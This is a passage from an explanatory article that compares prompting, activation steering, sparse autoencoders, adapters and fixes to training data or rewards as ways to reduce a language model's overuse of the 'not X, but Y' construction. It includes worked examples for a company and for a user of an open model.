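The steering vectors described earlier mostly belong in the second-to-last row. Prompting clearly outperformed the best trained steering direction on the 9B model, scoring 1.07 to 0.63. The gap was much smaller on the 2B model.

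In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the benchmark underrated sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled data to choose the features and tuned each one's strength separately, some sets of features scored about as well as LoRA. Prompting still did better. They describe steering with features as "*controlled* damage" to the model.

Steering can also become less effective as the target becomes more specific. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested coarse and fine-grained targets on Gemma 2 9B. From the coarsest level to the finest, the score for steering with a difference of averages fell from 2.76 to 0.07, and the score for RePS, a trained steering method, fell from 2.94 to 1.72. Prompting stayed at about 3.0. A single construction is a fine-grained target, so these results suggest that simple steering vectors would work poorly on it.

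The broadest recent comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, covered 23 methods, including LoRA and full fine-tuning, and also favoured prompting over activation steering. Trained steering methods generally offered a better trade-off between effect and side effects than training-free ones. Steering often still worked on prompts in other languages, but the answers tended to become less fluent and relevant.

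Nearly all of this evidence concerns adding a concept, whereas removing a habit means suppressing one. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained RePS to do both. RePS continued to suppress concepts under prompts designed to defeat the restriction, while the same prompts defeated a plain instruction. This resistance is useful against dangerous content but may be a drawback for style, because a user who asks for a story about Elara should get one.

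### Choosing a method with access to training data and rewards

Suppose a company's model uses "not X, but Y" 40 times per 10,000 words in speeches, compared with 15 times for people, but matches the human rate in other writing. The company should look for the cause first, as OpenAI did with the goblins. It can give its reward model pairs of speeches that differ only in this construction and see which version scores higher. It can also count how often the construction appears in its fine-tuning examples and preference data.

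If the construction appears in 120 of 1,000 chosen answers but only 100 of the rejected ones, preference training probably encourages it. The company could equalize the counts and keep the useful corrections by removing 20 pairs in which only the chosen answer contains the construction and the correction is unneeded. Fixing the data or the reward is better than subtracting the habit later because it doesn't push the finished model away from anything else it has learned. If the company can't identify the examples responsible, it could try steering during training.

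These fixes take effect only in the next training run. Until then, an instruction that applies only to speeches is the simplest remedy. If many customers use the model without the company's instructions, an adapter makes more sense. The company could train it on speeches with the unneeded corrections removed and add a drift penalty on other genres. The company would then choose the adapter strength that brings speeches to about 15 and compare the result with the model from just before the edit. For a fixed phrase, FTPO would be better than an adapter trained on whole speeches.

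### Choosing a method for an open model

Suppose someone runs an open model with 8 billion parameters to write essays, and it uses the construction 60 times per 10,000 words instead of 15. This user can edit the weights but can't inspect the rewards or the training data.

An instruction is still the best place to start. A flat ban could eliminate the construction, as it did in the larger Claude models, so the instruction should allow a correction when readers are likely to hold the mistaken belief. The user then has to count the corrections in a large enough sample of text. At the human rate, fifty essays of 600 words each would contain about 45 corrections, and the count would usually fall between 32 and 58 by chance.

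A small model may follow the instruction only partly, as Haiku did. The user could then add a second pass that rewrites only the unneeded corrections. The extra computation hardly matters for a few essays a day, but for thousands, training an adapter once and running it at partial strength may take less. Boggia's adapter needed only one graphics processor. If the problem is a list of fixed words, the Antislop sampler can suppress them without training, and FTPO can make the change permanent.

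Subtracting a weight vector and steering the activations should be the last methods tried. No published study has tested either one on this construction, and a single user is unlikely to generate the thousands of answers needed to rule out rare but serious side effects.
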